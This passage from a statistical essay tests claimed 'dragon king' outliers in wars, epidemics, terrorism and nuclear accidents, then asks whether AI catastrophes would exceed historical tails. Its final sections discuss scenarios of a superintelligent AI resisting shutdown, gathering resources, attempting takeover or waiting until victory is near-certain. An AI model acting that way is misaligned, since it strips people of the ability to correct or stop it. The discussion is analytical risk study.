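The transformed death toll Z is almost the same as the actual toll Y when Y is small compared with the upper limit H, and goes to infinity as Y approaches H. Z can therefore follow a power law with no upper limit while Y stays below H. With H set at the world population of 7.7 billion, the Black Death's 137.5 million deaths become 138.7 million, an increase of less than 1%. A toll of 3.85 billion, half the world's population, becomes 5.3 billion.

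For epidemics above the threshold, the resulting mean is 20.1 million deaths, compared with an average of 13.9 million in the record. Cirillo and Taleb call the higher figure the shadow mean because it is not visible in the data and has to be calculated from the fitted tail.

But the limit hardly affects the estimated chance of an extreme catastrophe. Under their fit, an epidemic that kills more than 200,000 people has a 0.41% chance of killing more than half of humanity. Without the transformation, the same curve would give 0.50%. The formula keeps the tail almost straight until the toll is a large share of the population, and no data support that choice. A different transformation with the same limit could bend the tail at 200 million deaths and fit the record about as well.

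Cirillo and Taleb did not test for dragon kings, but their fit shows that the Black Death was not unusually large. The fit predicts that 1.0 of the 25 epidemics would be at least that deadly, and one was. The second-largest, the Plague of Justinian, killed an estimated 62.5 million. With b of 0.62, the probability of a gap at least this wide between the two largest epidemics is 61%.

The death tolls are very uncertain. To check their result, Cirillo and Taleb varied each toll by up to 20% and then removed up to seven epidemics at random, and the tail stayed extremely heavy each time. But their table gives a range of 17 to 100 million for the Spanish flu, so varying the tolls by 20% is a mild test. The table's Covid-19 toll of 133,500 dates from April 2020. The World Health Organization later estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, which would make Covid-19 the sixth-deadliest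 epidemic in the table.

One of their arguments for an infinite mean is also weaker than it looks. They plot the largest toll as a share of the running total. This share should shrink towards zero if the mean is finite, and they find that it doesn't. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) points out that the share shrinks very slowly even for a lognormal with a finite mean that describes the epidemic data. With only 72 epidemics, the plot cannot show whether the mean is finite.

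A tail this heavy doesn't require a special mechanism. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, notes that death tolls can follow a power law even when growth rates vary much less. Suppose an epidemic starts with L deaths and grows at rate g for a time t, so that the toll is X = Le^(gt). If the chance that g exceeds a value y is e^(−λy), then

$$P(X > x) = P\left(g > \frac{\ln (x/L)}{t}\right) = \left(\frac{x}{L}\right)^{-\lambda/t}$$

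When b is 0.62, one epidemic in 55 grows at more than four times the average rate, and its toll is more than 630 times L. An ordinary spread of growth rates can therefore produce both small epidemics and very large ones.

### Was the Spanish flu a dragon king?

Wheatley and Sornette reached the opposite conclusion about epidemics by using a different background. They took 1,368 outbreaks between 1900 and 2015 from a disaster database and added four influenza pandemics that it lacked. For the 168 outbreaks since 1960 with more than 300 deaths, they estimated b at 1.05, which implies a much thinner tail than Cirillo and Taleb's. They then asked whether 14 events with more than 10,000 deaths, 13 of them before 1960, were outliers relative to this tail.

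By that standard, the Spanish flu was far outside the normal range, since the tail predicts only 0.0006 epidemics with 50 million deaths. In Cirillo and Taleb's list, however, it is only the third largest.

Each background is biased. Old records contain few small epidemics, which makes the historical tail look heavier and can hide outliers. The modern outbreaks took place in a world with antibiotics, more vaccines and better sanitation, so earlier epidemics look abnormal beside them. Wheatley and Sornette say that the modern data can at least show how unusual the old epidemics would be if they happened now. That comparison is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the Spanish flu differed in kind from other epidemics of its time.

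A more basic problem is that the p-value from their formal test seems too low. They added only the smallest of the 14 events, a cholera outbreak in Egypt in 1947 with 10,276 deaths, to the modern sample and reported a DK-test p-value of 0.002. But about 20 of the outbreaks since 1960 killed more than 4,300 people, so the Egyptian outbreak was at most 2.4 times as large as the next largest. With an exponent b of 1.05, a ratio that small should give a p-value of about 0.4 or more.

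The only epidemic since 1960 suspected of being a dragon king is the 2009 swine flu, which killed an estimated 150,000 people or more. The fitted tail predicts 0.25 epidemics at least that large, which gives a p-value of 0.22. That estimate of the toll comes from a statistical model of excess deaths. Laboratories confirmed only about 18,500 deaths, and the tail predicts two epidemics with at least that many.

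Wheatley and Sornette suggest that the Spanish flu was so bad because crowded army camps and troopships spread the virus while wartime censorship delayed any response. This mechanism is plausible, but they proposed it after the fact. The outbreak model gives better reason to expect a separate group of large epidemics, because it predicts one from the reproduction number without using death tolls.

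### Nuclear accidents by radiation released

The claim about nuclear accidents comes from *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* by Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015). They compiled 174 accidents between 1946 and 2014 from published sources, counting any event at a nuclear energy facility that caused a death or at least $50,000 of property damage. They measured severity both by radiation released and by cost.

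The radiation measure is the Nuclear Accident Magnitude Scale. If R is the release in terabecquerels, a unit of radioactivity, the magnitude is

$$M = \log_{10}(20R)$$

Only 33 of the accidents have a score, and 15 of those score above 3.5, where the researchers began their fit. The four largest form a cluster: Chernobyl (8.0), Three Mile Island (7.9), Fukushima (7.5) and Kyshtym (7.3). The next largest scores 5.2, so it released less than a hundredth as much radioactivity as Kyshtym.

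Wheatley and colleagues fitted a mixture model with a separate bell curve for the cluster. The mixture model fitted significantly better than a single power law (p = 0.04) and gave each of the four accidents at least a 94% chance of belonging to the separate group. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that above magnitude 5 an accident can become uncontrollable as one failure leads to another.

The evidence for dragon kings among nuclear accidents is a cluster of four accidents at or above Kyshtym's magnitude. Chernobyl alone is not surprising, since the fitted background predicts 0.6 accidents at least as large. The background predicts 1.0 accidents at or above Kyshtym's magnitude, and the chance of getting four is about 1%. That chance rises to about 6% if the exponent is fitted to all 15 accidents instead of only the smaller ones. Both percentages are too low because the cutoff for counting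 was chosen to match the cluster.

Wheatley and Sornette later ran several tests on the same scores.

| Test | Top 15 accidents | Top 20 accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture | p = 0.01 | p = 0.06 |
| Outward | p = 0.015, four outliers | p = 0.67, no outliers |
| DK-test | p = 0.13 | p = 0.33 |
| Inward | p = 0.48 | p = 0.84 |

They prefer the mixture test because the suspected dragon kings form a cluster, and the top 15 because the curve bends below that point. Both choices are sensible, but they made them after looking at the data. The mixture test is also prone to false positives in samples this small. The p-value fell from 0.04 to 0.01 between the two papers, although the fitted mixture was identical.

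The four accidents also probably did not all have the same mechanism. Kyshtym was an explosion in a waste tank at a plutonium plant, while the other three involved damage to reactor cores. Three Mile Island released mostly noble gases, which disperse and do little harm compared with the iodine and caesium from Chernobyl. The scale adds up radioactivity regardless of the substance, so these two accidents score almost the same.

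There is still a good physical argument for a cluster. A reactor core contains a limited amount of radioactive material. If an accident gets past the barriers, much of the volatile material may escape at once, so the releases from severe accidents could be close to a similar maximum. These releases would form a separate peak, like the largest divergences in the two circuits, without making releases beyond the peak more likely.

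### Nuclear accidents by cost

The cost figures, in 2013 dollars, include property damage, evacuation, cleanup, lost output, fines, legal claims and $6 million for each death. Fukushima cost $166 billion, nearly 60% of the total for all 174 accidents. Chernobyl cost $32 billion, and a 1995 accident at Tsuruga in Japan cost $15.5 billion.

Wheatley and colleagues treated these three as suspected dragon kings and applied the DK-test to accidents since 1980 at a range of thresholds. The median p-value was 0.099, and the middle half of the values lay between 0.086 and 0.11. They took this consistency as evidence, but the tests used mostly the same accidents, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

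None of the three accidents, Fukushima, Chernobyl and Tsuruga, stands out from the fitted power law when tested individually. A power law fitted to the smaller accidents has an exponent b of 0.61 and predicts 0.29 accidents at least as costly as Fukushima, for a U-test p-value of 0.25. The p-values for Chernobyl and Tsuruga are about 0.18 and 0.12. Wheatley and Sornette got a p-value of 0.05 from the DK test by using fewer than the 20 costliest accidents, but a mixture test on the same costs found no evidence of dragon kings.

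The result also depends on leaving out accidents before 1980. The researchers split the record at 1980 because costs seemed to change after Three Mile Island. The median cost fell from $283 million to $77 million, the tail became heavier, and the two periods differed significantly (p = 0.015). But the split removes an $8.2 billion accident at Rocky Flats in 1957 and several others above $2 billion, which widens the gap between Tsuruga and the next most costly accident. With the earlier accidents included, the DK-test p-value for the top three rises to about 0.18 for a threshold of $800 million and 0.64 for $20 million. For radiation, the researchers used the whole record, and two of their four dragon kings happened before 1980.

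The link between radiation and cost is weak as well. The Tsuruga accident was a sodium leak at the Monju reactor that released no radiation, so a runaway release cannot explain its cost. The radiation exponent is also only about half the cost exponent when both are on the same scale. Wheatley and colleagues describe the exponents as similar, at 0.72 for radiation and 0.61 for cost, but the first is per factor of ten and the second uses natural logarithms. Converted to natural logarithms, the radiation exponent is 0.72/ln 10, or 0.31.

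Some of the costs are highly disputable. Belarus has estimated its own losses from Chernobyl at $235 billion over 30 years, seven times the data's figure for the whole accident. Using the higher figure would strengthen the case for dragon kings. The search used English-language sources, so it probably missed many smaller accidents in non-English-speaking countries.

Wheatley and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is too small to describe the dragon kings' costs well. When they gave costs above $1.1 billion a heavier tail, the estimated chance of Fukushima-sized damage in a year rose from 0.8% to 1.3% at their highest accident rate. This increase is small compared with the uncertainty in the exponent.

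### Comparing the four records

The table applies the same check to each record, using the published fits.

| Record | b | Threshold | Largest event | Predicted number at least as large | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interstate wars | 0.53 | 7,061 battle deaths | Second World War | 0.8 | 57% |
| Terrorist attacks | 1.4 | 10 deaths | New York, 2001 | 0.36 | 30% |
| Epidemics since 429 BC | 0.62 | 200,000 deaths | Black Death | 1.0 | 63% |
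| Nuclear accidents, radiation | 0.31 | Magnitude 3.5 | Chernobyl | 0.6 | 45% |
| Nuclear accidents since 1980, cost | 0.61 | $30 million | Fukushima | 0.29 | 25% |

The fits for wars and epidemics each include the largest event, which makes that event look slightly less unusual. Leaving out the Second World War lowers the predicted number for wars from 0.8 to about 0.6.

The absence of an outlier is most informative for terrorism, because its tail is the thinnest. If b is known to be 1.4, a test of the gap would have been certain to detect a mechanism that made what was already the largest attack ten times deadlier. For wars, the chance of detecting such a mechanism is 17%, and a future war would need to kill billions of people to stand out.

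Dragon kings have been claimed among epidemics as well as nuclear accidents, the only technological record of the four, so the nuclear claim doesn't by itself show that technology is especially prone to them. Sornette was an author of both studies, which looked for groups of outliers, while Clauset and Woodard tested one attack and Cirillo and Taleb tested none. The difference between the records partly reflects who examined them and what they looked for.

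The exponent does not explain the nuclear claim. Nuclear accident costs have about the same exponent as epidemic deaths. The exponent for radiation is much lower, which should have made a positive result less likely, because a single outlier is harder to detect when the exponent is lower.

Measuring accidents by cost affects how they rank. At $6 million per death, Fukushima's cost equals about 28,000 deaths, far more than the accident caused. That cost depends largely on how many people the government evacuated and how thoroughly it cleaned up. Fukushima might not be near the top of a ranking by deaths. However, the strongest nuclear result uses radiation, so the choice to measure by cost cannot fully explain the nuclear findings.

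The more likely reason is that the amount of material in a reactor core limits the size of an accident, so severe releases can cluster near that limit. Wars and epidemics involve populations of very different sizes and have no common maximum below the number of people alive. If this is right, the cluster should appear among core-damage accidents when researchers leave out waste tanks, which would remove Kyshtym, and count only the harmful isotopes, which would lower the score of Three Mile Island. Chernobyl and Fukushima would then be the only clear members.

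## Allowing for an unseen mechanism in a forecast

A forecaster who can't tell from the tests whether a dragon-king mechanism exists still has to give a probability. Extending the fitted tail amounts to assuming that there is no such mechanism. The alternative is to include one with a small weight. If w is the probability that an event comes from the separate mechanism, then

$$P(X > x) = (1-w)\,B(x) + w\,D(x)$$

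Here B(x) is the chance that a background event exceeds size x, and D(x) is the chance that an event from the separate mechanism does. The mixture test uses the same kind of model but estimates w and D from outliers in the record. In a forecast, the record may contain no outliers, so the forecaster has to get w and D from another source.

### How a small weight can dominate

B(x) shrinks steadily as x grows, but D(x) may stay close to 1 up to very large sizes. Suppose every war of the separate kind kills more than a billion people, so D(x) is 1 up to a billion. The table gives the chance that a war above the threshold exceeds each size, using Clauset's fitted line as the background.

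| Deaths exceeded | w = 0 | w = 0.1% | w = 1% | w = 5.8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 2.1% | 2.2% | 3.1% | 7.8% |
| 100 million | 0.63% | 0.73% | 1.6% | 6.4% |
| 1 billion | 0.19% | 0.29% | 1.2% | 6.0% |

With w at 1%, the mechanism accounts for about a third of the chance of passing ten million deaths and 84% of the chance of passing a billion. It contributes more than the background when w exceeds roughly B(x), which is one war in 540 at a billion deaths.

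This depends on D as much as on w. If wars of the separate kind all killed between 20 and 50 million people, they would add nothing to the chance of a billion deaths, and the forecast at that size would be slightly below the fitted line.

### The upper bound on w

Suppose that none of 50 past events came from the separate mechanism. The chance of such a record is (1 − w)⁵⁰, which falls to 5% when

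$$w = 1 - 0.05^{1/50} = 0.058$$

So the 95% upper bound on w is about 5.8%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the same formula for small drug trials in which no patient has a particular side effect. A common shortcut, the "rule of three", divides 3 by the number of events and gives 6%. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require this rule for side effects that did not appear in trials.

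At the upper bound, the mechanism adds 5.8 percentage points to the chance of a billion deaths, about thirty times what the background contributes. The record is therefore compatible with any forecast from 0.19% to 6.0% per war.

The upper bound of 5.8% is not an estimate of w. With about 28 wars above the threshold per century, a w that high would imply an 81% chance of at least one war with more than a billion deaths every century, compared with 5% under the fitted line. A Bayesian estimate is lower but depends on the forecaster's prior beliefs. If the forecaster starts by treating every value of w from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the average after 50 events without a dragon king is 1/52, or 1.9%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard starting point, gives 1.0%. Both estimates are still five to ten times the fitted line's probability that a given war above the threshold kills more than a billion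 people.

Waiting for more data hardly helps. Bringing the upper bound below 0.19% would require about 1,600 wars above the threshold with no dragon king among them, which would take 5,700 years at the historical rate.

### What the bound assumes

The calculation assumes that someone would have recognised any past dragon king. Similarly, when a drug trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. Nobody could have overlooked a war that killed a billion people, so the assumption is safe in this example. It is much less safe for a mechanism that makes a war ten times deadlier, because the ratio test has only a 17% chance of detecting one even when it acts on the largest war. If each past dragon king had a 17% chance of being recognised, the upper bound on w would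 be 34%.

It also assumes that people would be here to read the record whatever had happened. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, describe how this assumption failed in a safety argument for particle accelerators. Physicists had argued that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time and have not destroyed the Earth. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that nobody could have observed the Earth's destruction. If a mechanism kills everyone when it acts, any record that people can read will show no dragon kings from it, however large w is. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the argument with a model of when planets formed and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year, but the accelerator had already run for five years on the basis of the flawed argument.

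Finally, the upper bound is valid only if w was the same throughout the record. If the mechanism was possible in only ten of the 50 events, the other 40 are irrelevant and the bound rises to 26%. Only five of Clauset's large wars began after 1939. If those were the only wars that could have become a full nuclear exchange, the bound would be 45%.

If a mechanism did not exist at any point during the record, the bound is 100%, so the record contains no information about w, and a longer record from the same period would not help.

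### Estimating w from other evidence

A good model of the mechanism can supply both w and D. In the outbreak model with R = 1.1, for example, w is the 18% chance that an introduction takes off, and D follows from the sizes of the large outbreaks. A health official who had measured R could calculate both for a town that had never had an epidemic.

Physical limits, such as the amount of radioactive material in a reactor core, are more useful for estimating D than w. D(x) is zero above the limit, but the limit doesn't show how often events get close to it.

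Forecasters who have neither a good model nor a relevant record rely on judgement, and their estimates can differ enormously. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) estimated the risk of human extinction from bioweapons in several ways.

| Method | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| Survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk | About 220 in a million |
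| Model of accidents and misuse in pathogen research | 0.016 to 0.8 in a million |
| Power law fitted to terrorist attacks | 1.4 in a million |
| Power law fitted to wars | 0.5 in a million |

The survey's median answer was a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100. The table spreads that chance evenly over 92 years. The highest figure is about 14,000 times the lowest.

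The survey asked directly about the quantity of interest, but the respondents had chosen to attend a conference on catastrophes and nobody had checked their accuracy as forecasters. The model started from a published estimate of laboratory accidents in the United States. Millett and Snyder-Beattie multiplied that estimate by eight to include deliberate misuse and research in other countries, then assumed that one in 10,000 of the resulting pandemics would threaten humanity's survival. They call this last number "somewhat arbitrary", but a critic can see it and replace it, which is impossible with a survey answer.

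The power-law figures also depend on judgement. The calculation for wars starts the power law at a single death. If the 97 wars it uses each killed at least 1,000 people, as in the Correlates of War catalogue, starting the power law at 1,000 deaths would make the risk 17 times higher.

### Doubt about the forecast itself

Ord and colleagues use a formula with the same two terms to allow for mistakes in a risk assessment. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the assessment's argument is sound, then

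$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If the argument is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The total risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues infer from the rate at which journals retract papers that a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is optimistic.

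One of their examples is the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, in which experts overlooked a mechanism. The designers expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy.

A mechanism that may not exist affects a forecast differently from one that is known to exist but rarely acts. Suppose a newly possible mechanism has a 10% chance of being real and, if real, would produce 10% of events. The chance that the next event is a dragon king is then 1%, the same as for a mechanism that certainly exists and produces 1% of events. But over 28 events, the chance of at least one dragon king is about 9% for the uncertain mechanism and 25% for the known one. A forecaster who treats the uncertain mechanism as a known but rare one will therefore overstate the chance of at least one dragon king over a century.

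### Can a forecaster use w to assert any risk?

One objection is that w is arbitrary. Anyone can set w to 5%, imagine a mechanism that kills a billion people and announce at least a 5% risk of that many deaths. If the mechanism is new, no past event can contradict the claim.

Ord and colleagues consider an extreme version of this objection. Their method might seem to forbid everything, since nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. They reply that no plausible mechanism links the pencil to the end of the world, so holding it seems just as likely to be disastrous, and the two risks cancel out. This answers the pencil case but doesn't show how large w should be when there is a plausible mechanism.

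*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses the related problem of Pascal's mugging, in which a large enough threatened loss seems to justify any precaution, however unlikely the loss. It recommends relying on the expertise of the people who raise the concern. That is a weak safeguard, because these people usually already think the probability is high. The paper better answers the objection that such probabilities are not objective, using the example of the space shuttle Challenger. The engineers who warned against the launch had no large statistical trials to draw on either, and NASA still had to decide whether to launch.

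A forecaster has to choose a value for w. Leaving out the second term sets w to zero, and 50 events without a dragon king don't justify zero any more than they justify 5%. The possible errors also differ in size. If the tail of war sizes bends down, so that a war with a billion deaths is impossible, the fitted line overstates the chance of one by 0.19 percentage points. If there is a separate mechanism, the line could understate that chance by nearly 6 percentage points.

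This reply justifies including the term but not any particular value, so the forecaster has to accept some constraints:

- The forecaster should describe a mechanism that could produce an event of the stated size, with evidence that does not come from the sizes of past events.
- The upper bound applies to all the mechanisms together. Ten mechanisms with a w of 5.8% each would add up to 58%, but the record limits their total to 5.8%. A higher total needs a reason why the record doesn't apply, such as a new technology.
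- The forecast should appear alongside the result for w = 0 and for a range of other values. At a billion deaths the forecast is little more than w itself, so someone who reports 1.2% is mostly reporting a judgement that w is 1%.
- The forecaster should say in advance which observations would raise or lower w. If the mechanism also predicts smaller disasters, their frequency is a check on it.

Ord and colleagues also recommend having other people repeat the calculations independently, and having one team try to demonstrate the risk while another tries to assess it objectively. None of this makes w precise, because experts can follow every rule and still disagree by orders of magnitude, as they do about AI.

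### Lookalike distributions

*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) applies the mixture to businesses that replace part of a process with AI and have no record of how the AI fails. The analyst borrows a "lookalike" distribution from a similar process, such as the picking times of older warehouse robots, and adds a small probability ε of drawing from a heavy-tailed distribution instead. Perrier sets ε, which corresponds to w, at about 2% by judgement and proposes revising it as incidents occur.

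In Perrier's simulation of a delivery business with three stages, replacing every stage with AI reduced the chance of a total cost or delay above 30 units from 17% to 5%, but the average over the worst 5% of cases rose from 50 to 63. When Perrier linked the stages differently, AI raised both the overall average and the worst cases. Perrier chose the failure rates and the heavy tails, so these results follow from the assumptions and are not evidence about AI.

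One of the heavy tails also adds too few large errors. For AI demand forecasts, ordinary errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, while extreme errors follow a lognormal with a mean of 3.74. About 32% of the ordinary errors are larger than 10 in either direction, compared with 5% of the extreme ones. The extreme component contributes more than the ordinary one only for errors above about 44, where each contributes a probability of around five in a million. A heavy-tailed formula is not enough, because D has to be large at the sizes that matter.

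An analyst can realistically revise ε for a warehouse. If no extreme failure occurs in 149 daily runs, or about five months, the analyst can reject ε = 2% at the 5% level. Observing 149 wars above the threshold would take more than five centuries.

### Insurers and regulators

Swiss insurance regulation has used almost exactly this kind of mixture. Cambou and Filipović (2013), in *Scenario Aggregation*, describe the Swiss Solvency Test, which determines how much capital an insurer must hold. The regulator listed scenarios such as a market crash or a pandemic and gave each a small probability c. The insurer's actuary estimated the extra loss ℓ in each scenario. If F(x) is the probability in the insurer's own model that the annual loss is at most x, the adjusted probability is

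$$F_{\text{new}}(x) = c_0\,F(x) + \sum_i c_i\,F(x - \ell_i)$$

where c₀ is the probability of a year with no scenario. The required capital was the average loss in the worst 1% of years, so small weights could have large effects. Suppose an insurer breaks even on average and loses an average of 100 million francs in its worst 1% of years. Adding a scenario with a 0.5% probability and an extra loss of 1 billion would raise the required capital to at least 550 million.

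The scenarios had the same purpose as w. FINMA, the Swiss regulator, explained in 2012 guidance that they were meant to correct models that often capture extreme events poorly (quoted in Cambou and Filipovic, 2013, *Scenario Aggregation in the Swiss Solvency Test*).

Critics objected that the probabilities were subjective, and Cambou and Filipović add that the method increased the capital requirement even for insurers whose models already allowed for the scenarios. They propose raising a scenario's probability only when the insurer's model puts it below a minimum set by the regulator. A forecaster who wanted at least a 1% chance of a war with a billion deaths would raise the fitted 0.19% to 1%, instead of adding 1% on top. Cambou and Filipović also acknowledge that subjective scenarios avoid the risk of choosing the wrong distribution.

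Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority has required insurers to allow for "events not in data" when setting aside money for future claims, without specifying a mixture. Its guidance, PRA (2016), rejects simple percentage increases that insurers do not justify. It also requires insurers that remove outliers from their data to allow for them, unless the insurers can show that similar events could not happen again.

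Some allowances of this kind include no new mechanism. Kirk and Krvavych report that 2011 guidance from the insurance market Lloyd's recommended a method based on truncated distributions, which treats the data as a curve with its extreme end missing. Restoring that end corrects for a short record but still extrapolates a single curve.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) calls on insurers and regulators to develop catastrophe scenarios for AI, because the technology changes too quickly for models fitted to past claims. It also notes that three companies supply the underlying models for more than 80% of business deployments, so one defect could cause losses at many insured firms at once. Insurers can measure their exposure to this specific mechanism for unusually large losses before it has ever caused a catastrophe.

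## Whether an AI catastrophe would lie above the historical tail

AI systems have not yet caused a disaster comparable to a large war or epidemic, so forecasters have no AI catastrophes to fit a curve to. They can extrapolate from other disasters, or they can argue that AI would break the pattern. The argument that it would break the pattern goes like this:

1. An AI catastrophe would have a mechanism that past disasters lacked.
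2. That mechanism would produce very large catastrophes more readily than middling ones.
3. The largest catastrophes are therefore more likely than the tail fitted to past disasters implies.

The first premise would make an AI catastrophe a dragon, and the second gives a reason to expect a king.

### A mechanism that past disasters lacked

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes the scenario behind the first premise. Someone builds a superintelligent AI, one that far exceeds human abilities, and gives it a goal that turns out to be harmful. More resources help with almost any goal, and the AI can't achieve its goal if people switch it off, so it gathers resources and resists shutdown. Extra computing power then makes it better at acquiring still more. Natural systems usually limit this kind of growth, as when predators become fewer because they run short of prey.

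Past disasters also had limits on their growth. Epidemics run short of people to infect, and wars end when one side can't or won't continue. Enemies in war make plans, but both sides are human, so neither is vastly more capable than the other at everything. The premise is therefore more convincing for superintelligent AI than for weaker systems.

Grilo and Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had written about defences against human extinction, debated this premise online in April 2024. *Saving lives in normal times is better to improve the longterm future* (Grilo, 2024) had assumed that population losses follow a power law. Cotton-Barratt objected that this assumption made the estimated risk of very large losses small. He said the largest events are often much larger than a power law predicts, and cited dragon-king theory. Grilo replied with two counterexamples. David Roodman had argued that the tail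 for solar storms falls faster than a power law, and Grilo had found the same for wars.

Cotton-Barratt answered that almost all the risk of extinction in a given year comes from powerful new technology, which could supply the separate mechanism that a dragon king needs. Grilo said his estimates already allowed for unknown causes. He accepted that nobody could rule out dragon kings, and he thought he saw one in the annual war deaths. But he pointed out that the tail beyond it still fell faster than a power law.

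Cotton-Barratt overstated what dragon-king theory has established, since the largest war, terrorist attack and epidemic on record are each about as large as the fitted tail predicts. But Grilo's evidence from wars doesn't refute the point about technology, because the wars in his data were fought without that technology. The first premise remains possible but untested. Cotton-Barratt thought this possibility was enough to justify concern, even at the risk of wasting some resources.

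The main difficulty with the premise is that AI might kill people through wars and epidemics. One of Kasirzadeh's own scenarios includes AI-designed pathogens and regional conflicts that escalate. The size of a war may depend on weapons, alliances and the willingness to surrender, whether or not AI helped to start it. AI catastrophes of this kind would then have the same distribution of sizes as ordinary wars.

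The old forecasts would still be too low if AI catastrophes inherited those sizes. If AI doubled the number of wars, it would double the expected number above every size. If it made each war ten times deadlier, the chance that a war exceeds any given large size would rise by a factor of 10^0.53, or about 3.4, using Clauset's exponent. But the tail exponent would stay the same in both cases, and no separate group of giant wars would appear.

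To produce dragon kings through war, AI would have to change how wars grow once they are already large. It might do this by removing a limit on escalation, such as war fatigue. Fatigue is one possible reason why very large civil wars tend to de-escalate, and autonomous weapons aren't subject to it, but nobody has shown that fatigue is what stops large wars.

### Everyone or no one

A second exchange, in November 2024, was about the second premise. In *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, Dickens (2024) explained why he donates to groups that work on AI risk. In the comments, Grilo asked him how likely human extinction was. Dickens roughly estimated a 30% chance that AI causes extinction and perhaps a 20% chance that superintelligent AI arrives within ten years. Grilo multiplied them to get a 6% chance of extinction within ten years.

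Grilo then compared this figure with the sizes of wars. He used a tail exponent of 1.60, which gives a war a 2.5% chance of becoming ten times as deadly. Killing everyone means killing ten times as many people as killing 10% of them. If AI catastrophes followed the same power law, the chance of losing at least 10% of the population would therefore be

$$\frac{0.06}{10^{-1.60}} = 2.39$$

A probability of 239% is impossible, and Grilo took this as a sign that 6% was far too high.

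However, 1.60 is almost certainly a density exponent, so the tail exponent is 0.60. The figure is the mean of published estimates for battle deaths, which range from 1.35 to 1.74, and Clauset's density exponent of 1.53 lies within that range. A tail exponent of 1.60 would also make the Second World War nearly impossible. Starting from Clauset's threshold, it predicts only 0.0002 wars that deadly among 51, compared with 0.8 under his own fit. With the correct exponent, the calculation becomes

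$$\frac{0.06}{10^{-0.60}} = 0.24$$

A 24% chance of losing at least a tenth of humanity within ten years is very high, but it is not impossible.

The same mistake reversed a conclusion Grilo drew in the comments on his earlier post. He compared wars that kill 10 to 100 people with wars that kill 100,000 to a million, and calculated that the smaller wars account for 251 times as many expected deaths, so preventing them would save more lives. With a tail exponent of 0.60, the larger wars account for 40 times as many expected deaths as the smaller ones.

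Correcting the exponent still doesn't fully justify the 6% figure. Extended to smaller disasters, the same power law implies nearly four AI catastrophes with at least eight million deaths each within the ten years, and more than 800 with at least 1,000 deaths. Hardly anyone expects that many. Grilo's argument therefore still holds in a weaker form. If AI disasters follow a power law like the one for wars, the chance of extinction must be well below 6%.

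Dickens rejected the power law because he thought superintelligent AI would most likely kill either everyone or no one. He put the chance of an AI catastrophe that killed about 10% of people within ten years at roughly one in a thousand, and gave the example of a country that lets an AI control its nuclear weapons. Grilo pointed out that the chance of losing *at least* 10% of people includes extinction, so on Dickens's figures it must be slightly above 6%. Dickens's figures therefore imply about a 98% chance that an AI catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity would kill everyone, while the power law with b = 0.60 implies 25%.

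The outbreak model shows that such a gap can arise. With R = 1.5, an outbreak either dies out after a few cases or infects 58% of the town. An AI's attempt to take control might similarly fail early, while people can still switch it off, or succeed completely. But when R is close to 1, outbreaks of many sizes occur. Similarly, an AI only slightly more capable than the people opposing it might kill millions before they stopped it. Dickens's view therefore requires that AI either quickly goes from too weak to win to too strong to stop, or waits until it is almost certain to win.

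Grilo's own estimates were far lower. He put the chance of extinction within ten years below one in a million, and a power law he had fitted to forecasts of small AI catastrophes gave a 0.004% chance that an AI malfunction would cause extinction before 2100. Dickens replied that even someone 99% confident in this model should get most of their estimate from other models. For example, giving 1% weight to a model with a 6% risk and 99% weight to Grilo's gives 0.064%, 16 times his figure. Grilo answered that power laws probably overestimate the chance of extinction, because tails usually fall faster at the largest sizes. That would justify lowering the 0.004%, but not ignoring a mechanism that the power law leaves out.

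### Harm that builds up gradually

Kasirzadeh argues that AI could cause a catastrophe through an "accumulative" path, in which many smaller harms weaken the economy, politics and public trust until an event that a healthy society could have survived causes a permanent collapse. She thinks discussions of AI risk have focused too much on sudden catastrophes caused by a single superintelligent system.

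She illustrates this with an imagined world in 2040. Deepfakes have made public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40% of earlier jobs, and criminals target household devices. None of these harms threatens civilisation by itself. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power across three continents. Financial markets crash, riots spread, failures in healthcare and communications worsen the disruption, and governments struggling with crises at home can't coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

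If catastrophes happened this way, medium-sized disasters would be common before the largest ones, contrary to the second premise, and people would have a chance to notice the trend. But the accumulative path still ends in a sudden, very large collapse once society has become fragile enough. It therefore gives us more reason to doubt that a catastrophe would come without warning than to doubt that it would be extremely large.

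It also raises the problem of what counts as one event. A disaster database might list the blackouts, riots and wars separately, each with an ordinary death toll, and show no giant event. The same problem arises when a market falls by 10% on three successive days. An analyst who added up the deaths across the whole collapse might find an enormous outlier, but would first have to decide which wars and famines to include.

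Such a collapse might not be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. Covid-19 is good evidence that a shock can spread worldwide, but societies recovered from it, so it doesn't show that a global collapse would be irreversible. If most collapses stopped short of extinction, the accumulative path would produce catastrophes of many sizes, which might fit an ordinary tail.

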